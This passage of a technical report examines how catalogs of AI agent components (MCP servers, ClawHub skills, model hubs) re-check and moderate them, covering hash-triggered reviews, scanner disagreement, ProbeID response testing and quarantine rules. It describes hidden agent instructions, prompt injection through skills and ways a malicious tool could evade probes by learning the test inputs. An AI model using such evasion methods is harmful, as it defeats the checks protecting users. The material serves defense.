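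A sweep and an expiry date both make a check due after some time, but they differ in what happens if nobody does it. If a team falls behind with a sweep, the component stays approved, whereas an expired approval takes it off the list until someone renews it. Expiry therefore protects users when a review is neglected, but it sometimes removes a tool that works well.

Expiry dates are a weak way to detect changes. Of the 747 outdated verdicts in Bharti's scanner, only 13 had passed their expiry date. A shorter expiry period would have caught more, but the content hash identified all of them regardless of age. Operators need expiry dates as well as hashes, because a hash doesn't show that a component has gone a year without a review.

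The expiry period should begin on the date of the company's own check, not the registry's publication date. Bharti found that the publication date resets whenever the publisher releases a new version, so a server with weekly releases would always look new. After the study, Bharti also stopped the scanner from assessing any registry copy more than 24 hours old, so that a new approval doesn't begin with outdated text. The scanner now marks a verdict as stale when the text changes, but it keeps any warning in place so that a publisher can't remove it by rewriting a sentence.

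### An example with 1,000 approved servers

Suppose a company has approved 1,000 MCP servers, and 8.6% of them rewrite their descriptions in 88.6 days, the rate given in the previous section. About 86 servers will change in that time, or roughly one a day. The company can re-check every server every 30 days, or compare hashes daily and review a server whenever its hash has changed.

| | 30-day sweep | Review after each detected change |
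|---|---|---|
| Reviews per day | 33 | About 1 |
| Reviews in 88.6 days | About 2,950 | 86 |
| Average wait before a changed server gets a review | 15 days | Half a day |
| Longest wait | 30 days | 1 day |
| Automatic hash comparisons per day | None | 1,000 |

The comparison assumes that changes occur evenly over time, that reviewers examine a changed server on the day they detect the change, that every review takes equally long, and that the company's servers behave like those in the registry as a whole. On these assumptions, reviewing after each change takes about one thirty-fourth as much work as sweeps and is 30 times faster. A sweep can also miss a description change that the publisher reverses before the next review.

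The estimate of one review a day is probably too low because it counts each server once, even if the server changes several times. Bharti made this mistake in the first version of the study and corrected it in the second. Counting every change gives 2.04 changes a day per 1,000 servers, so the company should plan for about two reviews a day. The revised share of servers that had a description rewritten within 89 days is 6.85%, which would mean 69 servers here instead of 86.

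Server age matters more than either correction. Bharti found that during a server's first week in the registry, descriptions changed at 3.6 to 7 per 1,000 servers a day, depending on which servers he counted. By the tenth week, the rate was 0.7 a day. A company that approves mostly established servers might need less than one review a day.

The workload rises sharply if the company reviews every change to a registry entry, including new version numbers. About 1.47% of servers change their entries each day, which would mean about 15 reviews a day for 1,000 servers, nearly half the daily average for the monthly sweep. Pinning servers makes this manageable because the company can ignore most new releases and review only the ones it wants to adopt, as long as it watches security advisories for the versions it keeps.

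The most important assumption is that a change will alter whatever the company hashes. New code on a remote server may not, and then only a sweep will bring the server up for review. Nobody has measured how often to run these sweeps. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) calls for "periodic rescanning" of tools but, as Bharti points out, gives no interval. Bharti's data don't supply one either.

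A company can still choose sensible intervals based on how much the hashes cover. About half of the entries in the official registry offer only a remote address. If the same is true of the 1,000 approved servers, the company could sweep the 500 remote servers every 30 days and the 500 installable ones every 90 days. That takes about 17 and 6 reviews a day, respectively. The two a day that follow detected changes bring the total to about 25, fewer than the 33 of the plain monthly sweep. Changed descriptions would wait half a day on average for review, and hidden changes in a remote server about 15 days. User reports, new advisories and flaws in the admission check would add reviews, often many at once, so the company needs some spare capacity.

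## Carrying out a new check

When a re-check is triggered, it makes sense for reviewers to start with quick steps, such as comparing hashes, and use the results to direct the slower ones, such as running a component in isolation or reading its code.

### The order of work

Suppose the company that approved parcel-tracker 1.0.0 is considering version 1.1.0. Its reviewers could work through six steps.

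1. Fetch what users receive. The reviewers download the package from npm with all its dependencies, as an employee's application would. The source code on GitHub is no substitute, because a publisher can put different code in the package.
2. Compare it with the approved record. They check the files, dependencies, tool definitions and publisher against what they saved for version 1.0.0, and find the reworded description.
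3. Scan the files and instructions. Scanners look for known malware, dangerous code and hidden instructions in everything the component contains, including secondary documents like the one that held the malicious instructions in the Paperclip skills.
4. Follow outside links. The reviewers open each page to which the component sends an agent, find out who owns the address and save a copy for the next comparison.
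5. Run the component in isolation. They start it on a machine without real data, give it fake credentials, and record the files it opens, the programs it starts and the addresses it contacts.
6. Decide, or pass the case to a person. If the evidence is clear, the catalog's rules settle the outcome. Otherwise someone reads the component.

A check may need to continue even when the files match the approved record. If a better scanner prompted the check, reviewers still have to scan the unchanged files again. For a remote server, they would have only the server's tool definitions and answers to examine.

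Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) followed a similar order when they scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces for *Beyond Maliciousness*. Of these, 2,871 declared a dependency, and 99% of them had at least one without a fixed version. In 75 cases, a dependency came from a host that an outsider might be able to take over. Their check confirmed that each named package existed, but not that it was the one the skill's author meant, so a lookalike package would pass.

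Their work also shows why reviewers should run the agent once without the component. In a small group of skills with such a control run, the agent used the command line and read environment settings every time, even with no skill loaded. A reviewer who saw only the run with the skill might have blamed the skill for both.

Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested how much each kind of evidence adds. They began with a tool's description, then added the requests it made to the operating system, its effects in a mock run and finally its source code. Eight of the 16 test tools were malicious versions of real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions. Using everything except the source code, their rules judged 88% of the tools correctly. The reported scores are consistent with the rules missing two malicious tools and blocking no harmless ones. Adding the source code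 exposed more risky behavior but also led the rules to block more harmless tools that had powerful functions. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate for a real catalog, but the test suggests that more evidence can make an automatic decision worse.

### ClawHub's automatic scans

In February 2026, after researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw began scanning every published skill with VirusTotal. According to the trade publication TechInformed, ClawHub computes a hash of each uploaded bundle and looks it up in VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no record of the bundle or no AI analysis of it, ClawHub uploads it for analysis. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses Google's Gemini model, then summarizes what the skill does, including whether it downloads outside code or reads sensitive data.

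According to OpenClaw's February announcement, ClawHub automatically approved skills judged benign, added a warning to those judged suspicious, and immediately blocked downloads of those judged malicious. It also re-scanned all active skills daily to find any that had turned malicious since their last scan.

Unlike Hugging Face's scans at each commit, daily re-scans can also catch malware in unchanged files once VirusTotal can detect it. They wouldn't catch a change to a linked page, as in AIR's demonstration, unless the scanner also opens the page. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that the scans can't catch prompt injection, in which an attacker uses ordinary language to redirect an agent. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called the scans "one layer" and said more would follow.

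By the end of May, ClawHub had made VirusTotal's result one of several inputs to a system called ClawScan, which also received results from two other scanners and information about the skill's publisher and history. A language model used these inputs to classify the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026), the open-source version released in June, keeps each scanner's raw results, so a reviewer can see what a verdict was based on.

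The audit still looks for mismatches between what a skill declares and what it does, but OpenClaw's documentation doesn't treat powerful functions as bad in themselves. A skill that needs an email password is acceptable if it declares this and its purpose requires it. The audit pages now also include results from A.I.G, a scanner made by Tencent's Zhuque Lab. These results serve as evidence but don't decide the verdict. ClawHub lists the current labels as Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious, and owners who think a label is wrong can request another scan.

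According to the documentation, A.I.G version 0.2.1 can't read compiled Python files, so OpenClaw rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the problem. This is a good model for other catalogs, because if ClawHub treated an unreadable file as a pass, attackers could put their code in that format. The MCP Registry made that kind of mistake when it accepted container entries whose ownership it couldn't check.

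### Three scanners that rarely agree

In *ClawHub Security Signals* (June 2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues compared the three scanners behind ClawScan. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. Their sample was the latest public version of 67,453 skills, nearly the whole marketplace on 31 May. They counted a scanner as flagging a skill if it returned "suspicious" or "malicious".

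| Scanner | What it looks for | Skills flagged | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware, and files or addresses with a bad reputation | 5,225 | 7.7% |
| Static analysis | Dangerous patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords | 4,434 | 6.6% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and requested powers that could make an agent do harm | 32,856 | 48.7% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three scanners flagged just 468 skills, or 0.69% of the marketplace. For any pair of scanners, the skills both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills either flagged. Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scanners agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. It ranged from 0.045 to 0.082.

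Some of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It accounts for 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. It also flagged more than seven times as many skills as static analysis did, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis flagged. It flagged 79% of them.

VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so comparing them avoids this problem. Both flagged the same 586 skills, compared with about 343 expected from random flagging at the same rates. The overlap is still very low, at 6.5%, so the disagreement is real.

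Koc and colleagues attribute the scanners' disagreement to what each one examines. VirusTotal recognizes malware in bundled files, while SkillSpector judges whether instructions give an agent too much power. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 that ClawScan judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. The explanation is convincing for VirusTotal, but SkillSpector's low count of malicious skills may have another cause. It returned no result for 1,247 skills, which the comparison treats as unflagged, and some of the malicious skills may be among them.

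### What the disagreement means for automatic removal

An operator might want to delete skills automatically whenever a scanner flags them. The published counts show how different deletion rules would have affected ClawHub on 31 May.

| Rule | Skills removed | Removed from the 206 judged malicious | Removed from the 41,743 judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags the skill | 35,600 | 156 | 15,273 |
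| VirusTotal flags it | 5,225 | 150 | 1,847 |
| Static analysis flags it | 4,434 | 26 | 1,355 |
| SkillSpector flags it | 32,856 | 14 | 13,633 |
| All three flag it | 468 | 14 at most | Not published |

None of these rules is good enough. Removing every skill that any scanner flags would take down more than a third of the clean skills and still miss 50 malicious ones, which ClawScan identified from other information. Removing only the skills that all three scanners flag would miss at least 192 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal alone does best, but only about 3% of the skills it flagged received a malicious verdict. ClawHub's February rule was narrower and blocked only skills that VirusTotal's analysis labeled malicious. The published counts don't separate those skills from the ones labeled suspicious.

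The verdicts in the table come from ClawScan, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rather than from people. ClawScan had the scanners' results before giving its verdicts, which probably makes the scanners look more accurate than they are. A "malicious" verdict also doesn't always mean malware. One skill in that group openly advertised ways around the tests that websites use to block automated visitors. ClawHub may reasonably refuse to host it, but that is a policy decision that a malware scanner can't make.

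Having people review every doubtful skill isn't practical. A team that reviewed 100 skills a day would need more than eight months to get through the 25,504 suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues suggest focusing human review on disputed cases, such as skills that only one scanner flagged. But that group contains 29,153 skills, so an operator would need a narrower rule, perhaps starting with skills that have many users and access to credentials.

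### Reading a skill and running it

Pandey and colleagues compared two other methods between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They took 2,362 skills from ClawHub and 3,947 from another marketplace, skillsmp, leaving out the most popular skills and those hardly anyone used. A language model read every file in each skill. An agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and in most cases a model from a different company judged the record of the run.

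The two methods together flagged a possible threat in 336 skills, but only 11 were flagged by both. Reading the files alone flagged 292, and the sandbox alone flagged 33. The results differ partly because one run exercises only a small part of a skill. Half the skills appeared able to use a command line, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so. Some skills contained a setup script that changed the agent's lasting configuration, but the sandbox never ran it because no other file mentioned it. A sandbox run that flags nothing is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe.

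The combined scan judged 206 skills malicious, by coincidence the same number as in Koc and colleagues' study, and 132 suspicious. To check for missed threats, reviewers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that the scan had judged benign, and found no threats. This puts the share of missed threats below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the scan would have missed about 125 threats among the 5,971 skills it judged benign, more than a third of the number it flagged. Pandey and colleagues built the scanner they were testing, and at the time of writing their reviewers hadn't finished checking how many of the flagged skills were harmless.

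The scan also didn't always repeat its own verdicts, which stayed the same in 84% of 89 re-scans. Most changes affected skills close to the line between two verdicts, but two skills went from benign to flagged. Pandey and colleagues estimate that benign verdicts are about 98% consistent. At that rate, re-scanning ClawHub's 41,743 clean skills would flag roughly 800 of them even if no files had changed. An operator who re-scans daily should therefore record whether the files, the scanner or only the verdict has changed, and repeat the scan if only the verdict has.

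For such changes, Pandey and colleagues apply a more serious verdict automatically but hold a less serious one until a person has reviewed it. The exception is a more serious verdict caused by a pattern that has raised false alarms before, which a person also reviews first. Holding less serious verdicts protects users if the scanner wrongly clears a skill, but it can leave harmless skills flagged until someone reviews them.

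### Model files, loading code and weights

Models need different checks because a model can contain stored weights, code that prepares the model for use, or both. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five model hubs: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. In the January study, only Hugging Face automatically scanned uploads each time a publisher changed a model. No hub isolated the code that runs during loading.

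File scanners can find known malware, leaked passwords and dangerous functions in pickle files, but they are much less useful for checking the code that loads a model. Some models have a new design that standard software doesn't support, so publishers include Python files that define how to build the model. If a developer sets the `trust_remote_code` option in the common Transformers library, the library runs these files with the developer's own privileges. Siddiq and colleagues found around 45,000 repositories with such code, including 36,697 on Hugging Face, or 1.7% of its models.

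Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners for malware and unsafe model files, including Picklescan, on these repositories. None reported anything in the code that could run during loading. The scanners mainly examine stored model files and not the Python code beside them, so these results don't show that the code was safe.

Most findings from the tools that do read Python code were weak evidence of a security problem. Bandit reported weaknesses in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories, but 78% of its findings were for a routine programming statement that seldom matters for security. YARA, which searches files for patterns associated with malware, matched 7%, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Siddiq and colleagues didn't treat these matches as clear evidence of malware. In a re-check, a reviewer would probably learn more from reading the differences between the approved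 loading code and the new version than from counting such findings. The reviewer should then load the model in isolation, since the hub won't have done so.

Altered weights are even harder to detect, and the January study didn't measure them. Weights are numbers, so they contain no dangerous functions for a scanner to find. The SafeTensors format keeps code out of the file but doesn't limit how the weights make the model behave. Comparing hashes shows whether the weights have changed, but not whether the cause was tampering or ordinary retraining.

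Reviewers can instead test the model's behavior, although a backdoor may escape such tests. They can take a similar approach with tools that run on someone else's machine.

### Testing a tool by its answers

A hash of a tool's definition stays the same when only the code behind the definition changes, so checking the hash won't reveal the new code. ProbeID may catch it by comparing the tool's answers with earlier ones. Chen and colleagues published ProbeID in October 2026, together with their eleven-week test of pinned servers.

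1. When the operator approves a tool, ProbeID generates test inputs that fit the tool's input format, including extreme values and optional fields. It sends them to the tool and stores the answers as the trusted reference.
2. It strips out timestamps and similar details, as in the eleven-week test, and puts the rest into a standard form.
3. At a re-check, it draws a random sample of the stored inputs, keeps the choice secret and sends them to the current tool.
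4. It gives each new answer a distance from the stored one, between 0 for a match and 1 for the greatest difference, and averages the distances.
5. It accepts the tool if the average is at or below a threshold, and refuses it otherwise.

One part of the threshold is the tool's normal variation, which the operator measures by sending the trusted tool the same inputs twice. The other is an error term for the chance that the sample isn't typical. Chen and colleagues also use ProbeID to pick the genuine tool from several with copied descriptions, but a catalog operator usually has only one tool to test under each name.

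### An example with 64 test inputs

Suppose parcel-tracker is a remote server with one tool, which always gives the same answer to the same input, so its normal variation is zero. The operator tests it with 64 independent inputs and wants 95% confidence. For a single tool, Chen and colleagues give the error term as

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2*m* )

where *m* is the number of inputs and δ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. It states that the average of *m* independent values between 0 and 1 will be ε or more away from its true value with a probability of at most 2e<sup>−2*m*ε²</sup>. Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

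With these numbers, ln(2/0.05) is ln 40, or about 3.69. Dividing by 128 gives 0.0288, and the square root is about 0.17. ProbeID therefore accepts parcel-tracker if the average distance is 0.17 or less.

A replacement must differ by twice that amount, about 0.34, before the operator can count on ProbeID refusing it, because the sample may understate the true distance by up to 0.17 and the measured distance must still be above the threshold of 0.17. If the true distance is 0.25, for example, a sample could give 0.15, and ProbeID would accept the replacement.

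| Test inputs | Error term | Difference needed for a reliable refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.51 | None is large enough, since it would have to exceed 1 |
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

An operator needs four times as many inputs to reliably detect a difference half as large. The meaning of a difference of 0.34 depends on how the operator measures distance. If any change in an answer counts as 1, the replacement has to answer about a third of the inputs differently to reach 0.34. Chen and colleagues also use a graded distance, which gives a small value when only part of an answer changes. Under that measure, a replacement could get one date wrong in every long reply and stay below 0.34.

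In ProbeID's tests of eight altered tools whose changes the stored inputs could reveal, the graded distance performed worse than counting any change as 1. When any change counted as 1, ProbeID wrongly accepted a replacement 15.4% of the time with 8 inputs, 0.6% with 32 and never with 64. The graded distance needed 512 inputs to eliminate wrong acceptances. Neither version rejected any of the genuine tools.

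If a tool always gives the same answer to the same input, the operator could use a stricter rule and refuse the tool after a single different answer. If a replacement answers one input in 20 differently, 64 random inputs have a 1 − 0.95<sup>64</sup>, or about 96%, chance of including at least one of those. Chen and colleagues tried sharper tests after seeing their first results, and these halved the number of inputs needed for the altered tools. A stricter rule will also refuse a tool whose owner has only reworded an error message, so a refusal should lead to a review, not automatic removal.

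### Changes that ProbeID misses

ProbeID depends on a trustworthy reference. If parcel-tracker was already malicious when the operator recorded its answers, the malicious behavior will count as correct. Like the eleven-week test, ProbeID also misses harm that leaves the answers unchanged, such as secretly copying delivery addresses. Adding more test inputs doesn't help with either problem.

They also don't help when the inputs never reach the changed behavior. Chen and colleagues altered ten tools in their agent study, and two passed regardless of the number of inputs. One worked on data that an agent had to create first, but the test inputs referred to data that didn't exist. The other accepted a complicated input format, and ProbeID could generate only seven different inputs for it, none of which revealed the change.

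Even a full set of inputs can miss smaller changes. In another study, Chen and colleagues made replacements that gave different answers to one input in 20, and these passed the check for 14 of 22 locally run tools. The table above helps explain why, since such a change produces an average distance of at most about 0.05, while the threshold for 512 inputs is 0.06 even for a tool with perfectly steady answers. Their later, stricter tests in the same study rejected every replacement that differed from the reference by more than normal variation, but only when the tests used the full set of inputs.

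Of the 59 tools that Chen and colleagues followed for eleven weeks, 16 gave answers that varied even on the first day. The operator has to add that variation to the threshold, which makes a replacement harder to detect. The guarantee doesn't cover tools that remember earlier requests, because it assumes independent results and one test of such a tool can affect the next.

Chen and colleagues also tested ProbeID by giving an agent 16 tasks that used four servers and replacing some of the tools with altered versions. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 tool calls they could check returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, 20 of 1,159 did, affecting nine tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. All the remaining wrong values came from the two tools that always passed. The agent had a perfect task-completion score in every run, with or without the altered tools, so an operator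 who monitored only task completion wouldn't have noticed the wrong values.

The test inputs must also stay secret. If a server's owner knows them, the replacement can give the old answers to those inputs and different ones to everything else. Drawing a random sample helps only while the owner doesn't know the full set, and an operator who uses all 512 inputs at every check reveals them all to the server. Drawing fewer inputs from a larger set and replacing the set's inputs from time to time would be safer, though the operator can record new reference answers only from a tool that is still trustworthy.

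Testing a tool also means running it. An operator can safely ask parcel-tracker about 64 deliveries, but 64 tests of an email tool would send 64 emails. Chen and colleagues therefore limit testing to tools that only read data or that run in a sandbox. For a remote tool that can send messages or delete files, the operator would need a test account from the server's owner, who would then know which requests were tests.

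## Deciding whether to flag, quarantine or delist

When a scanner flags a file or a tool gives a strange answer during a re-check, the operator often has to act before anyone knows whether the component is malicious. Waiting leaves new users exposed if it is, while removing a harmless component breaks the work of people who depend on it. Most catalogs therefore offer several responses between leaving a component alone and deleting it.

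### Seven responses and the evidence for each

| Response | Effect | Evidence that should be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Users see a caution but can still install the component | One specific sign of trouble that nobody has explained |
| Block on one version | Users can download only the other versions | A harmful change in that version, and a check that the others lack it |
| Quarantine | Nobody can download the component while reviewers examine it | A credible report or finding of serious harm, short of proof |
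| Deprecation | Users learn that the component is obsolete but can still install it | The publisher's own statement, or a weakness that nobody will fix |
| Delisting | The catalog no longer offers the component | A reviewer's confirmation that it is malicious or breaks a stated rule |
| Publisher ban | The account can't publish, and its other components usually disappear too | Signs that the publisher acted on purpose and was not the victim of a stolen account |
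| Erasure | The catalog's record disappears as well | Unlawful or harmful content in the record itself |

Catalogs rarely state how much evidence they require, so the last column is a suggested standard. It requires more evidence where a mistake would do more damage or the operator couldn't undo it.

Warning labels work best when they separate how dangerous a component seems from how much it can do. OpenClaw gives each skill on ClawHub an audit status and a separate risk level, which measures how much the skill could affect if it works as intended. A skill that publishes posts may get a "Review" status and a "Medium" risk level although nothing is wrong with it. "Pending" means that an audit hasn't finished, and "Error" means that it failed. An agent that installs skills without reading the labels gets no protection from them.

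Blocking one version can also protect users less than it seems to. On PyPI, a publisher can "yank" a release, after which installers skip it unless a user has pinned that exact version (PyPI, 2025). Yanking suits a release with an accidental fault but is a poor response to malware, because users who pinned the version still receive the malicious files.

PyPI's quarantine stops all downloads of a project. If an attacker takes over an established project and adds malware, the quarantine also blocks the clean older releases. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) accepts this drawback because such cases are rare on PyPI, and leaves quarantine of single releases for later.

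AI catalogs have more reason to add a way to block single versions, since the Paperclip skills and postmark-mcp both began clean. ClawHub's staff can already permanently revoke one version of a skill, according to Tessl's *ClawHub Moderation*, a published copy of the instructions they use. ClawHub then offers the newest safe version instead, or keeps the skill hidden if no usable version remains.

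### Wrongful removal and delay

Until August 2024, PyPI's administrators responded to malware mainly by deleting the project, and they could rarely reverse a deletion. PyPI had only one full-time security employee, and volunteers did the rest of the security work. PyPI (2024) reports that the time malware stayed online had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes, but one project reported around the 4 July holiday stayed up for about four days.

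Quarantine lets a PyPI administrator stop downloads of a project at once, even from a phone, and decide later whether to delete it. In the meantime the owner can't change the project, and an administrator can restore it in full. Between August and December 2024, administrators quarantined about 140 projects and deleted all but one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and administrators released it after its owner fixed the problem.

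A short calculation shows when quarantine is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a component is malicious, *H* the harm it does in each hour it stays available if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless component for an hour. Quarantine does less damage on average than waiting when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If an hour of exposure is 20 times as bad as an hour of wrongful blocking, blocking is justified once the probability that a component is malicious exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A detailed report from an experienced researcher would easily meet that threshold, but a VirusTotal flag alone might not. Only about 3% of flagged skills on ClawHub were judged malicious, so blocking every flagged skill would make sense only if exposure were more than 30 times as bad as wrongful blocking.

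Deleting a component needs much stronger evidence than quarantining it. Once a component is in quarantine, investigating for another day exposes no new users, so the operator gains little by deleting it quickly and could lose a harmless component for good. People who installed it before the quarantine are still at risk and need a warning whether or not the operator deletes it.

By this reasoning, PyPI could have quarantined projects on weaker evidence, since more than 99% of the projects it quarantined were eventually deleted. But malicious packages on PyPI may be easy to recognize, in which case the high deletion rate doesn't show that administrators waited too long.

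Operators can shorten the delay further by letting reports trigger a quarantine automatically. Under a proposal PyPI considered in December 2024, two reports would trigger a quarantine if at least one came from a researcher PyPI had approved. This requirement would make it hard for a rival to take down a project with false reports.

ClawHub had a more open rule. According to an early version of its documentation, from February 2026, it automatically hid any skill with more than three separate reports, and each user could have up to 20 active reports. Four cooperating accounts could therefore hide a competitor's skill. The rule was also weak against quiet malware, because users may never notice that a skill has stolen their passwords, and so never report it.

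ClawHub's *HTTP API*, the June 2026 reference for programs that use the marketplace, describes a moderation queue. Reports about plugin packages, which add code to OpenClaw, don't block downloads on their own. The reference doesn't mention the old rule for skills, so ClawHub may have dropped it.

### What the official MCP Registry removes

The registry's maintainers intervene much less. According to the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, they remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't function. They keep servers that are buggy, have security vulnerabilities, do the same job as another server or contain adult content.

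Some of these categories cover more than their names suggest. The malware category applies "regardless of intentions", so a researcher's harmless demonstration could qualify if it behaved like an attack. Illegal content includes hacking tools, which might cover some servers for legitimate security testing. Spam includes one server submitted many times under different names, so maintainers facing a flood of near-identical entries, like the one on ClawHub, could remove them all without proving that each was malicious.

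The registry's maintainers don't seem to apply the rule about broken servers very widely. Many of the npm servers in Afsar's sample failed to start, yet hardly any servers left the registry during Bharti's study.

According to Model Context Protocol's FAQ, a user reports a malicious server first to the package's host, such as npm or PyPI, and then by opening an issue on the registry's GitHub page with a title beginning "Abuse report:". The maintainers can denylist a reported entry and remove it from public access (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A publisher can appeal by opening a GitHub issue that names the server and explains why it doesn't meet the criteria for removal. The policy sets no deadline for reports or appeals and doesn't promise that a second person will review an appeal.

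The maintainers want an open registry, and they also have good reasons to leave most moderation to others. Only the package hosts can stop everyone from downloading a file. A volunteer team would also struggle to judge vulnerabilities. A large share of working software has some, and they are usually fixed in a new version. Removing a server over a minor flaw could harm its users more than the flaw would.

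This division of work suits packages better than remote servers. When an entry offers only a remote address, there is no package for a host to withdraw, and the only way left to report the server is a GitHub issue. If downstream catalogs each investigated the server, they would duplicate work and reach different answers at different times. Only the registry maintainers' decision is visible to all of these catalogs.

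The argument is also weaker for a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. The policy makes no exception for that case, so the entry stays listed unless the publisher withdraws it. An intermediate label set by the maintainers would let them warn users without taking responsibility for judging every program.

### Who may change an entry's status

Publishers gained the power to withdraw entries from the MCP Registry in February 2026. *Publisher-managed "deleted" support* (MCP Registry, 2026), which describes the software change, sets out three statuses. An "active" server is in normal use, a "deprecated" one is still available but its publisher advises against using it, and a "deleted" one no longer appears in ordinary listings. The publisher can change the status of one version or all versions at once and add a message of up to 500 characters, for example to name a replacement.

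Anyone with permission to publish a server can switch it between any of the three statuses, including from "deleted" back to "active". An honest publisher who finds malware in a release can withdraw it within minutes, without waiting for a volunteer, and one who deletes the wrong version can restore it.

A thief who takes over the publisher's account gets the same powers. In the parcel-tracker example, the thief could mark the clean versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.0 as deleted and leave only the malicious 1.2.0 active. If the owner regained access and deleted 1.2.0, anyone who still had a working login could restore it.

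A publisher may also be able to restore an entry that the maintainers deleted for malware. The description of the change makes no exception for such entries, and the moderation policy gives them the same "deleted" status. But neither document confirms that publishers can restore them, and the maintainers may block this in another way, such as through the denylist. A test on a private copy of the registry's software would show whether the software allows it, but not whether the maintainers take extra steps to prevent it.

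If such a restoration is possible, it would leave little trace. The software clears the status message when an entry returns to "active", so the maintainers' explanation would disappear and only the time of the last status change would remain. The registry could avoid the problem by recording who deleted an entry and letting only maintainers reverse deletions made by maintainers.

Model Context Protocol's official documentation is out of date. In July 2026 its FAQ still said that publishers couldn't delete a server, and its guide for aggregators still says that "deleted" typically means a server broke the moderation policy. Since February, "deleted" can also mean that a publisher changed a product's name. A catalog that treats every deletion as a sign of malware will therefore accuse some honest publishers, but treating deletions as routine may cause it to overlook a real threat. The message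 attached to a deletion could give the reason, but it is optional.

### Removal rules in other catalogs

ClawHub's staff moderate much more actively. Signed-in users can report malicious listings, misleading descriptions, impersonation, suspicious installation steps and use of undeclared credentials. Like the MCP Registry, ClawHub sends reports of ordinary vulnerabilities to the publisher. Moderators must write a note when they confirm or dismiss a report, and can hide the skill in the same step.

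ClawHub has three review states for plugin packages. "Approved" means a moderator has allowed a release, "quarantined" means it is awaiting further review, and "revoked" means moderators have withdrawn a release that users previously trusted. ClawHub refuses downloads of quarantined and revoked releases and logs every change. Auditors can learn more from these states than from the registry's single "deleted" status.

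As with the registry, it's unclear whether the owner of a skill on ClawHub can restore it after a moderator hides it. ClawHub's *CLI*, the guide to its command-line program, lists the owner among the people who can restore a hidden skill but doesn't cover this case. Revoking a version avoids the problem because the removal is permanent.

ClawHub's responses to publishers are harsher. A ban cancels the account's access tokens and hides all of its skills. If an administrator reverses the ban, the skills return but the tokens stay cancelled, so a thief who copied one can't use it again. ClawHub can also place a publisher under a moderation hold. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security document describes an automatic hold that hid all of a publisher's skills after the static scanner found one upload malicious. The hold was sensible if someone had stolen the account, since the thief could alter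 every skill in it, but severe if the scanner had wrongly flagged one file. OpenClaw's later documentation describes static results only as input to its main audit.

Publishers who lose access to their account can use an appeal form. If a scanner has blocked a version, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problem and upload a new version. This is fair to honest publishers, who would otherwise have to guess what went wrong. Attackers can also learn from the results, so a corrected version that follows a malicious finding deserves a closer look than an ordinary update.

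Hugging Face has published less about its procedure. According to its *Moderation* page, a user who reports a repository chooses among an ethical issue, a legal issue, a repository that doesn't work, and "other", and the report opens a public discussion. There is no category for malware. A public report warns other users early, but the attacker can read it too. The page gives no criteria for removal and no route for appeals. But Hugging Face can act quickly, as it did with the two malicious models that ReversingLabs reported.

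A company can set stricter rules because it knows its users and its reviewers. MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects, includes a registry for approved MCP servers. MLflow's *Manage Versions and Aliases* gives four statuses and the permitted changes between them:

| Current status | Possible next status |
|---|---|
| Draft | Active or deleted |
| Active | Draft or deprecated |
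| Deprecated | Active or deleted |
| Deleted | None |

Nobody can return a deleted version to use, which closes the gap in the MCP Registry but also makes a mistaken deletion final. A reviewer has to change an active version to draft or deprecated before deleting it. This extra step guards against accidents, but reviewers have to remember it in an emergency.

MLflow has no quarantine status, and the obvious substitutes, draft and deprecated, are unreliable. Suppose a company lists parcel-tracker 1.1.0 as deprecated and the malicious 1.2.0 as active. If a reviewer changes 1.2.0 to draft or deprecated, no version is active. MLflow's "latest" label normally points to the highest active version, but if there is none it points to the highest version that hasn't been deleted, which is still 1.2.0. An application that asks for the latest version would keep receiving the malicious one. The reviewer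 has to either delete 1.2.0 or, besides changing its status, make an older, checked version active.

### What happens to the name and the address

If someone else registers a removed component's name, that name can be as dangerous as the abandoned model names that Unit 42 registered. Catalogs handle this risk differently.

| Catalog | Who can use the name afterwards |
|---|---|
| PyPI | Often nobody, if administrators removed the project as malware |
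| ClawHub, after the owner deletes a skill | Any publisher, after 30 days |
| ClawHub, after staff remove a skill | Nobody under the 30-day rule |
| mctx | Only the former owner, after 7 days |
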